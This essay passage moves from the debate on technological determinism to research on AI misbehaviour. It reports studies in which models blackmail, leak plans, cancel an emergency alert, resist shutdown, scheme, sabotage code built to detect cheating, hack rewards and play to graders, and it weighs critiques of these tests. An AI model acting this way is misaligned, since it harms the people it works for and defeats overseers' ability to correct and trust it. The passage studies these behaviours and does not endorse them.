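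Assimakopoulos (2022) reports a further ambiguity, identified by the historian David Edgerton. Determinism can mean that the technologies a society uses determine what it is like, or that innovation determines how it changes. The claim about innovation appeals more to common sense but is easier for academics to attack. Refuting it does not refute the claim about use, because a city may depend completely on century-old sewers and power lines regardless of what is being invented there. Assimakopoulos also describes determinism as primarily a theory of society, whereas MacKenzie and Wajcman reject it most firmly as a theory of technology. Their criticism could therefore succeed completely without affecting determinism as he defines it.

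The two sides also had few tests that both would accept. Aberystwyth University's guide says that rigorous proof in this area is "difficult if not impossible". Winner made one of the rare predictions that somebody later checked. In his 1980 article, he warned that a society relying on plutonium for energy might need so much surveillance to prevent theft that it would erode civil liberties. In 1999, MacKenzie and Wajcman noted that uranium had not run short, and that the modest amount of fuel recycling had led to no such restrictions. But they thought the general form of Winner's argument still deserved attention. This was reasonable, since no country had come to rely on plutonium as he described, and events had therefore neither confirmed his argument nor counted against it.

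### The dispute returns over AI

Determinism had persisted outside this field. Wajcman (2002), in *Addressing technological change*, found that theories of social, cultural and economic change were still mainly determinist about technology. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), the sociologist Sally Wyatt asked why the belief persists. Part of her answer is that it fits everyday experience, because most people don't know where their machines come from or how they work, and simply adapt to what the machines require. The belief is also useful, because a manager can present job cuts as technologically necessary.

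Wyatt distinguished between people who use determinism to justify decisions, scholars who propose it as a description of history, researchers who adopt it as a method by starting from the technology when they study a society, and critics who fear that technology has escaped political control. She thought it was a mistake to dismiss all of them together or to hope that the belief would disappear. But she objected that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use", in a passage reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019).

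AI has revived the complaint. In a 2026 essay in Technology and Society, Zachary argues that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as a force acting on society from outside, and that social constructivism may have a "PR problem". He quotes Winner's 2001 complaint that the field's concepts work well for reconstructing past choices but are "distinctly impotent" for dealing with present ones. Zachary thinks nothing fundamental has changed since then, and proposes that scholars try taking the constraints technology imposes more seriously.

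His main example, Bernie Sanders's lecture on AI and employment, only partly fits the charge of determinism. Sanders describes AI as something that is happening to people, but he also insists that the harm is avoidable and calls for a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance. He takes the technology's arrival for granted, as determinists do, but unlike them he treats its effects as a political matter.

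Zachary's history of warnings is more persuasive. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction could almost certainly be achieved soon and warning him about German activity. The letter helped to start the American bomb project, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort. People who believe that a rival will build a dangerous technology anyway may be the ones who build it. AI companies that explain their work by pointing to rivals could be making the same mistake, or their rivals could be as close as they fear.

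In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) respond to Zachary with more confidence. They say that science and technology studies, the field where most of this debate took place, has "conclusively rejected" determinism. They think it survives because it is a "sticky" belief and because it lets the few people who control AI present their choices as inevitable. In their view, if people constructed a technology, people can reconstruct it. That doesn't follow, because people also constructed the electric power grid, and Hughes showed how expensive it became to change its direction.

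Tudge and Schmitt offer the Chinese model DeepSeek as proof that AI can follow more than one path, because its developers emphasised efficiency and access while Western companies emphasised scale. DeepSeek was made and released differently, but its responses still resembled those of an American model in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Companies with quite different strategies can apparently still produce systems that give much the same answers.

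In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses determinism to criticise claims about AI risk in more detail. He examines two scenarios from 2025 in which people gradually lose control. In one, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička accepts that determinist thinking can identify physical limits and likely routes of technical progress. But he objects that in both scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, as if nobody would notice and resist.

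He wants such scenarios to include social mechanisms, meaning recurring processes through which people and institutions affect what a technology does. For example, people interpret AI in different ways and may organise for or against it. Early choices can become hard to reverse, and the United States, the European Union and China may adopt AI at different speeds under different rules. People may also grow attached to AI systems or react against them.

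This is a fair criticism of any scenario that simply extends a trend, but showing that a mechanism exists doesn't show that it is strong enough to change the result. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that largely no longer needs human labour. As Jedlička notes, they also expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. He calls the gradual scenarios unlikely without estimating how much resistance would stop them, which is the same kind of question that participants in the older debate dropped.

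Most of these mechanisms concern how people respond to AI, so they have little bearing on whether a model would resist being shut down. The main exception is Jedlička's suggestion that early decisions about training data and rules leave "foundational imprints" on the behaviour of later models. He cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese regulations. If the regulations are the cause, a government can affect how a model behaves. But the authorities wanted those refusals, and the argument over default tendencies is mostly about behaviour that nobody asked for.

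## Staged tests of AI behaviour

Nobody can put a society in a chosen situation and watch what it does with a new machine, which is one reason the older dispute over technological determinism had so few tests that both sides would accept. AI researchers can do something similar with a model by inventing a situation, running the model through it hundreds of times, then changing one detail and running it again. The best-known tests, from 2025, gave models a chance to prevent their own shutdown or replacement, and many models took it. Researchers still disagree about whether these results reveal a general tendency or mainly reflect how the situations were built.

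### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests by Aengus Lynch and colleagues of 16 models from several companies. The legal scholar Salib (2025) describes the tests in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and could read the company's messages and send its own. In some versions the researchers gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The messages revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, other messages showed colleagues trying and failing to change Kyle's mind, so the model had few ways other than blackmail to prevent its replacement.

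Salib gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for five leading models, each from a different company. In another test, nothing threatened the model, but the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked the plans at least sometimes. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

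Claude Sonnet 3.6 leaked the plans in at least 99% of runs, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, leaked them in 4%. The same company trained both models within a few months of each other, so the behaviour can't come from being a capable language model alone.

Lynch and colleagues also ran control versions without the threat or the conflict. No model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, in one run out of a hundred. Salib concludes that the harmful actions were purposeful, at least in the sense that they depended on the threat. In another version, the researchers assigned no goal, and the model learned only that a better system with the same goals would replace it. Most models still used blackmail. Lynch and colleagues thought the likely causes were a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the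 set-up.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a simpler test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats it as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers asked 13 models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

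Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose. When the researchers told them to allow it, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after the researchers added that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The difference may be due to where the researchers put the instruction, which was sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts).

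In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause. They built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro but measured compliance more strictly. The model counted as complying only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down, so saving its answers first was a failure. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

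| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

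OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. A model with a perfect score could still fail occasionally. But Gemini's true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply in the original version, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They also warn that their wording might not work in a different environment. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even when the DeepMind researchers tried them in their version of the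 test.

A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their task, and says the team never claimed otherwise. The remaining disagreement is about what this implies. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task, from a general kind, in which training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across tasks. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

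A commenter replied that the narrow kind is enough for the classic argument, because a system that works out in each task that shutdown would get in the way will resist shutdown in most tasks. This is a fair reading of Omohundro, whose chess robot resisted because it couldn't play while switched off. But the distinction still affects what developers can do. If a model resists only for the sake of an instruction, a higher-ranking instruction can stop it, as happened here. The commenter expected such fixes to fail in the long run, because nobody can list in advance every harmful action that might help with a task.

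Thorstad gives further reasons for caution. There was only one task, it involved no serious harm, and the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. The last point holds only when the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted, and a real user may not think to give it.

### The comparison with ape language

The broadest criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, July 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It examines the evidence for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

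Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began well. Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded the exchanges and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim for the signs they expected. One of Nim's longer sequences began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange", which suggests he was repeating signs to get an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and the field lost its funding.

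Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies on anecdotes in the same way. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to operate the browser because the model couldn't.

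They also find that many studies lack a proper control condition or a test against a mundane alternative explanation. Bondarenko and colleagues reported that two models cheated at chess against a strong program. The evidence was good for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. But Bondarenko and colleagues also counted unexpected moves as cheating, because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A weak player makes unexpected moves even when it isn't trying to confuse anyone.

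They also complain that nobody has given a clear theory of what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. Many tests give a model two conflicting instructions inside a menacing story. If a model was instead told to recommend one dessert but had information that another was better, nobody would call it dangerous for wavering between them. Researchers could easily run this comparison, and it would help to show whether models behave differently when the conflict involves shutdown. The shutdown result wouldn't be harmless even if they behaved the same way, because a model that avoids shutdown by mistake still keeps running.

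Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretend" and "willing", which attribute beliefs and desires to a system that can play many roles. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

These criticisms don't apply equally to every study. Lynch and colleagues had controls, and Schlatter and colleagues reported rates for many models under several instructions. Summerfield and colleagues object to the blackmail test mainly because its designers put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of meeting its goal. They think the test therefore shows little about what the model would do in a less contrived situation.

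### Showing that something can happen

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail tests, welcomed much of the critique. He agreed that anyone measuring how likely a model is to misbehave needs good controls, because researchers can produce almost any behaviour by asking for it. But he said the blackmail tests were red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures. Anthropic trains its models not to harm people even in improbable situations, so a single clear case of blackmail is enough to show that the training did not fully work.

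Hubinger rejected the complaint about mentalistic language. He argued that if a model plays characters, those characters' goals matter, because the assistant people normally talk to is one of them. He also thought it very likely that the models were partly continuing what looked like a work of fiction. He considered this a failure too, because people don't want an assistant that resorts to blackmail whenever its situation resembles a thriller.

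This is a good defence of the tests as a way to find faults, but it means giving up the claim that the rates measure a default tendency. Readers who saw "96%" could easily have thought it measured one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, also accepts that such experiments may show a capability that researchers can draw out rather than a propensity.

A critic of the blackmail scenario ran a small follow-up in which changing the details greatly affected the results. The critic rewrote the scenario as an ordinary business decision, in which a company would switch one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a rival's model. Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it tried to undermine the switch, sometimes by inventing technical problems. The critic found this more alarming than the original result. The critic then altered one instruction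 that had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, and got very different results.

The number of set-ups researchers try before finding a behaviour also helps show how common it is. The member of the Palisade team said that shutdown resistance appeared in roughly the second thing they tried. If only 1% of similar set-ups produced it, the chance of finding it within two attempts would have been about 2%, so the behaviour was probably common among set-ups of that kind. One success in a thousand set-ups would be very weak evidence that a behaviour is common. Few published studies report how many attempts failed.

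### How a search biases later comparisons

A control condition doesn't solve the problem if researchers choose the scenario because it produced misbehaviour. Suppose a scenario has 20 wordings, each with one version that includes a threat to the model and one that doesn't. Suppose also that the threat has no effect, but quirks in the wording make the model misbehave in one of the 20 versions with the threat and one of the 20 without it.

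The researchers try the threatening versions until they find the one that produces misbehaviour, then remove the threat. The matching version has only a 1 in 20 chance of also producing misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour nearly always disappears, and they conclude that the threat caused it. If they had searched the versions without a threat instead, they would have concluded that threats make models behave well. This error is called circular analysis, because the researchers use the same results to choose the scenario and to test their explanation of it.

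Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty on a large scale in *SchemeArena*. They generated scenarios that gave the model a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, ran four models in each, and kept 400 scenarios in which at least one model schemed. They then varied the conditions for five models and found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming. This may well be true, but they had selected scenarios that produced scheming with a goal and a hint present, so we would expect some decline when they removed them, whatever the cause.

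### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Researchers at Summerfield's institute later tried to answer these criticisms with a better experiment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their questions and methods in advance, then ran 23 models from four companies 628,653 times. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning action a model takes on its own that breaks norms or goes against what people intended, whatever the cause. Their 11 environments gave models opportunities to behave this way. In one, a model sorting messages for a chief executive could withhold a recommendation to discontinue the model. In another, a model filtering email could mark a security alert about AI as spam.

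They did not try to estimate how often models misbehave in general, and such an average would have hidden large differences between situations. Llama 3.3 70B never misbehaved in 3,538 runs as a spam filter. When asked to review the work of copies of itself, it recommended them for use in nearly all of 7,118 runs despite signs of cheating, though some models may have misunderstood that task.

The researchers measured how the frequency of a behaviour changed when they altered the situation. If a model interferes with its shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or someone may have found wording that could make it do almost anything. The frequency alone is consistent with both explanations. If the model interferes just as often when nothing threatens it, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

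They varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, meaning that the instrumental convergence thesis gives some reason to expect them to matter. These included whether the model faced a threat and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

Circular analysis was a risk here too, because the first versions of the environments typically produced no misbehaviour and the researchers had to modify them, in some cases about a dozen times. To limit the bias, they tested each modification on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors, and looked for changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. This is much fairer than tuning a single threatening version, but some bias may remain because they deliberately used conditions such as goal conflict more often than their opposites.

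#### Reading an odds ratio

To separate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Their equation is

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* sets the starting level for a particular model in a particular environment, and each *c* is the effect of one factor. Adding an effect inside the brackets multiplies the odds, so an effect of ln 2, or about 0.69, doubles them.

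A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. A further factor of the same strength would make the odds 4 to 19, or about 17%. Doubling the odds turns 50% into 67%, and 96% into 98%. Odds are useful here because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first increases the odds more than fivefold and the second by only 17%.

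The researchers also estimated each group's share of the improvement in the equation's predictions. They averaged how much a group improved the predictions when it was added first and when it was added last. For example, if the strategic factors alone improve the predictions by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100, then the strategic factors add 60 when they go in first and 50 when they go in last. The average is 55, so their share is 55% of the total improvement.

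#### What the study found

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the equation explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most of the 17 models with enough data. These shares do not apply to all the misbehaviour, because in a few cases the researchers checked, the twelve factors often explained only a small part of the predictable variation. Details specific to each environment explained much of the rest.

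| Factor | Group | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Strategic | Large, nearly always an increase |
| Conflict between the model's goal and people's | Strategic | Large, nearly always an increase |
| Threat to the model | Strategic | Less consistent |
| Claims about whether people can read its reasoning | Strategic | Less consistent |
| Human review of its actions | Strategic | Weak and inconsistent |
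| Whether misbehaving would work | Strategic | Small |
| Instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour | Non-strategic | Large, usually a decrease |
| Instruction to act independently | Non-strategic | Large, usually an increase |
| Instruction on how to reason | Non-strategic | Usually as expected |
| Irrelevant material | Non-strategic | Differs between companies |
| Date | Non-strategic | No consistent direction |
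| Label for the reasoning section | Non-strategic | Very small |

The researchers then sorted the models into four groups by capability, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and its contemporaries up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Strategic factors had no more influence in the most capable group than in the least capable.

More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflict, although this varied considerably. The effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and much of it came from one environment, in which a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without a goal conflict, these models almost always sent it. With one, they often asked the user for clarification and missed the chance to send it. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and thought this could have an innocent explanation, since a person who notices a serious disagreement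 may reasonably check before acting. The trend is only weak evidence that models are becoming more inclined to pursue goals of their own.

### What this implies for instrumental convergence

The study provides some support for the view that models act strategically. Goals and goal conflicts increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one scenario. But someone who thought the models were only following instructions would also expect these factors to matter. A model that acts on a stated goal is doing roughly what the prompt asked, which is the narrow kind of convergence from the argument over shutdown.

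The factor most relevant to the thesis is whether misbehaving would work. An agent that breaks a rule to achieve something should stop when breaking it can't achieve that. In one environment, the model could withhold a message from someone whom the user was due to meet later that day anyway. Such changes made little difference to the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. The models may be responding more to the prominent features of a story. However, they may have missed the clues about efficacy, which were often subtle, while the clues about conflict filled several paragraphs.

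The equation is limited here because it gives each factor a separate effect and multiplies them together. The convergence thesis predicts more specifically that a threat should matter much more when the model can do something about it. A model that misbehaved only when it faced a threat and could escape it would fit the thesis very well, but the equation would represent that pattern as two separate, moderate effects. Testing the combination would be more informative than looking at either effect alone.

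For the same reason, the lack of a trend with capability doesn't refute the thesis. Bostrom's argument concerns agents that plan well and have particular goals. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not establish what any model believed about its situation or was trying to achieve, and they conclude that their work gives no direct evidence on those questions. Their results do make it less plausible that models' misbehaviour becomes steadily more strategic as they become more capable.

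The size of the study can also make it seem broader than it is. The 11 environments are variations on only six basic scenarios, and three of them adapt the email-agent scenario from Lynch and colleagues' tests. Another hundred thousand runs would make the estimates for these scenarios more precise but would not show whether they hold in other scenarios.

### Tests that models recognise

The Claude 4.5 models often remarked in several environments that they might be in a test. For this reason, Anthropic declined to publish full results from its blackmail scenarios in its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Willison quotes. The company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

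Models that recognise a test could bias its results in either direction. Salib notes that models in the blackmail tests misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake, which suggests that the reported rates are too low. But a model may also play a villain because the situation is obviously fictional, which would make the rates too high. A low score doesn't prove that a model will behave well elsewhere, because developers can train it on similar scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that such training reduced the scores of Anthropic's models on these tests without reducing misbehaviour on separate measures.

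Real instructions also differ from those in the tests. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research by a Google DeepMind team in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The team found that businesses almost never use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected other models from shutdown, and one of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language. Stressing the goal may therefore not be the only way to produce the behaviour.

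How much harm a tendency does depends on how often the triggering situation occurs. A model that misbehaves 90% of the time in a situation that arises once in ten million tasks would cause about nine incidents in 100 million tasks. A model that misbehaves in 0.01% of ordinary tasks would cause 10,000 over the same number. A staged test can estimate the 90% rate, but only records of real use can show how common the situation is.

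## Experiments that change how a model is trained

Researchers can use a staged test to estimate how often a finished model misbehaves in a given situation, but the test can't show how the model came to be that way. To find out, they can retrain the model with one thing changed. Historians of technology can't run such experiments. Noble, for example, could not observe how American industry would have automated its machine tools without the Air Force's money.

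These experiments also help predict how models that don't exist yet will behave, because researchers who know which part of training produces a tendency can at least say what to expect when developers do more of it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the group used to concentrate on testing models for scheming but now gives such tests second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". One of the group's central questions is whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default.

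### Text about AI in pretraining

Much of what people write about AI describes it going wrong, from science fiction to research on how a model might deceive its developers. Language models learn from this writing, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it affects the models' behaviour.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus documents that AI models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes decisions, while the other's showed them behaving badly.

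The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it serve the developers' goals or secretly make it serve its own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

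| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices in covered situations | Misaligned choices in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which carried over to new situations. The evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm is much weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The documents about misaligned AI also made no difference in new situations.

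The model trained on little text about AI provides better evidence that ordinary writing about AI worsens a model's behaviour. But the filter removed neutral discussion as well as gloomy predictions, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gloomy predictions.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a behaviour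 more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly. When they added documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect persisted after post-training.

Timing mattered less for the good examples. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. A company could therefore apply the method to a model it already has. The method also lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

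The study has several limitations. A single training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained each version only once and don't know how much the results would vary by chance. The models were too small to work as agents, so the study measured their answers and not their actions. Post-training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which companies now use heavily.

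### Predictions that help to come true

If the result holds for larger models, publishing a prediction that AI will seek power may make that outcome slightly more likely. Moore's law may also have been partly self-fulfilling, but only because managers read the forecast and planned around it, whereas a language model can learn from a forecast even if nobody believes it.

This makes staged tests harder to interpret. A model that resists shutdown may do so because staying on would help it finish a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, or because AI systems in stories usually resist. Training a model without those stories would help separate these explanations. The filtered model chose misaligned actions less often, but still chose them in 22% to 31% of cases. Nobody knows how many of those choices reflect a real preference rather than something close to a guess.

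These results do not imply that researchers should stop publishing warnings. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and developers choose the training text. Someone also has to describe a danger before anyone can write a story about an AI handling it well. Tice and colleagues drew their questions from writing about AI safety, and many of their most useful documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it.

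A self-fulfilling prediction can also be correct for other reasons. A rumour that a bank is about to fail may cause a run on it, but the bank may have been insolvent anyway. Optimistic predictions can be self-fulfilling too. If enough people write, as Cosmos Institute does, that AI systems absorb human norms and act on them, models trained on this writing may behave a little more as described.

### Narrow training with broad effects

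Post-training can change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

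The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but with the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, so training on flawed code was not enough to cause it. A likely explanation is that the original examples made the model more like a character who would deceive a user, and who has other bad habits too. This fits Cosmos Institute's claim that a model's ideas of help, harm and fairness come as a connected whole, which would also mean that training that damages one may damage the rest.

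Companies reward cheating by accident, though none would deliberately train its assistant to hide security flaws. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the effects of such rewards. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were open to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program early with the signal that normally means every test has passed.

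At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it became worse on many other measures, although nothing in the training rewarded that. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

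MacDiarmid and colleagues' most effective remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Pinch and Bijker argued that the same bicycle tyre meant different things to different riders. Similarly, the consequences of the same cheating depended heavily on how the developers described it. Later work found that inoculation prompting can still leave a model with undesirable habits.

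The study shows that realistic training can produce broad misalignment. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. Good examples in pretraining may not be enough to prevent such misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their method did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

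Developers who notice an unwanted trait may struggle to find its source. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers written by another model, its "teacher". The traits included confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in the email scenario of Lynch and colleagues. Deleting certain small sets of examples did not remove these two traits, but having a different teacher answer the same questions did. The blackmail therefore depended on the choice of teacher, though apparently nobody had intended it. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the answers transmitted the behaviour.

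### Models that try to please the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is a kind of behaviour, from reward-seeking, which is a way of deciding what to do. In one example, a program that was meant to race a boat learned to steer it in circles to collect points, and so hacked its reward without any concept of reward. In another, a language model might consider faking a test result but refrain because it expects the grader, the process that scores its work, to notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves exactly as its developers wanted.

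Therefore, if the grader rewards the right things, we can't tell from a model's good behaviour whether it is seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one programming style and OpenAI's leadership favours the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

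The documents have to put the two authorities in conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and the models inferred that the others shared it. To check the improved method, the researchers trained some models to please a known authority and confirmed that the method identified that authority.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among the other authorities changed much less.

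In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Copies of an early version broke it 40% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when they believed it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore mostly honest when it believed honesty would score well, even against its developers' apparent wishes.

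Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating copy's by 86.

These results come from programming tasks and a model that OpenAI never released in that form, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The documents may have had side effects, since both early copies broke promises less often than the same version had before it read any of them, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more likely to take honesty into account. The method also can't show why a model tries to satisfy the grader. A high score might be a goal in itself or a way to protect some other goal, as with the schemers in Carlsmith's report.

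*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, so it is far from decisive. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning of the relevant kind, or the replication may have missed something. Still, it is a reason not to treat it as established that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking.

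### How traits spread without a reward

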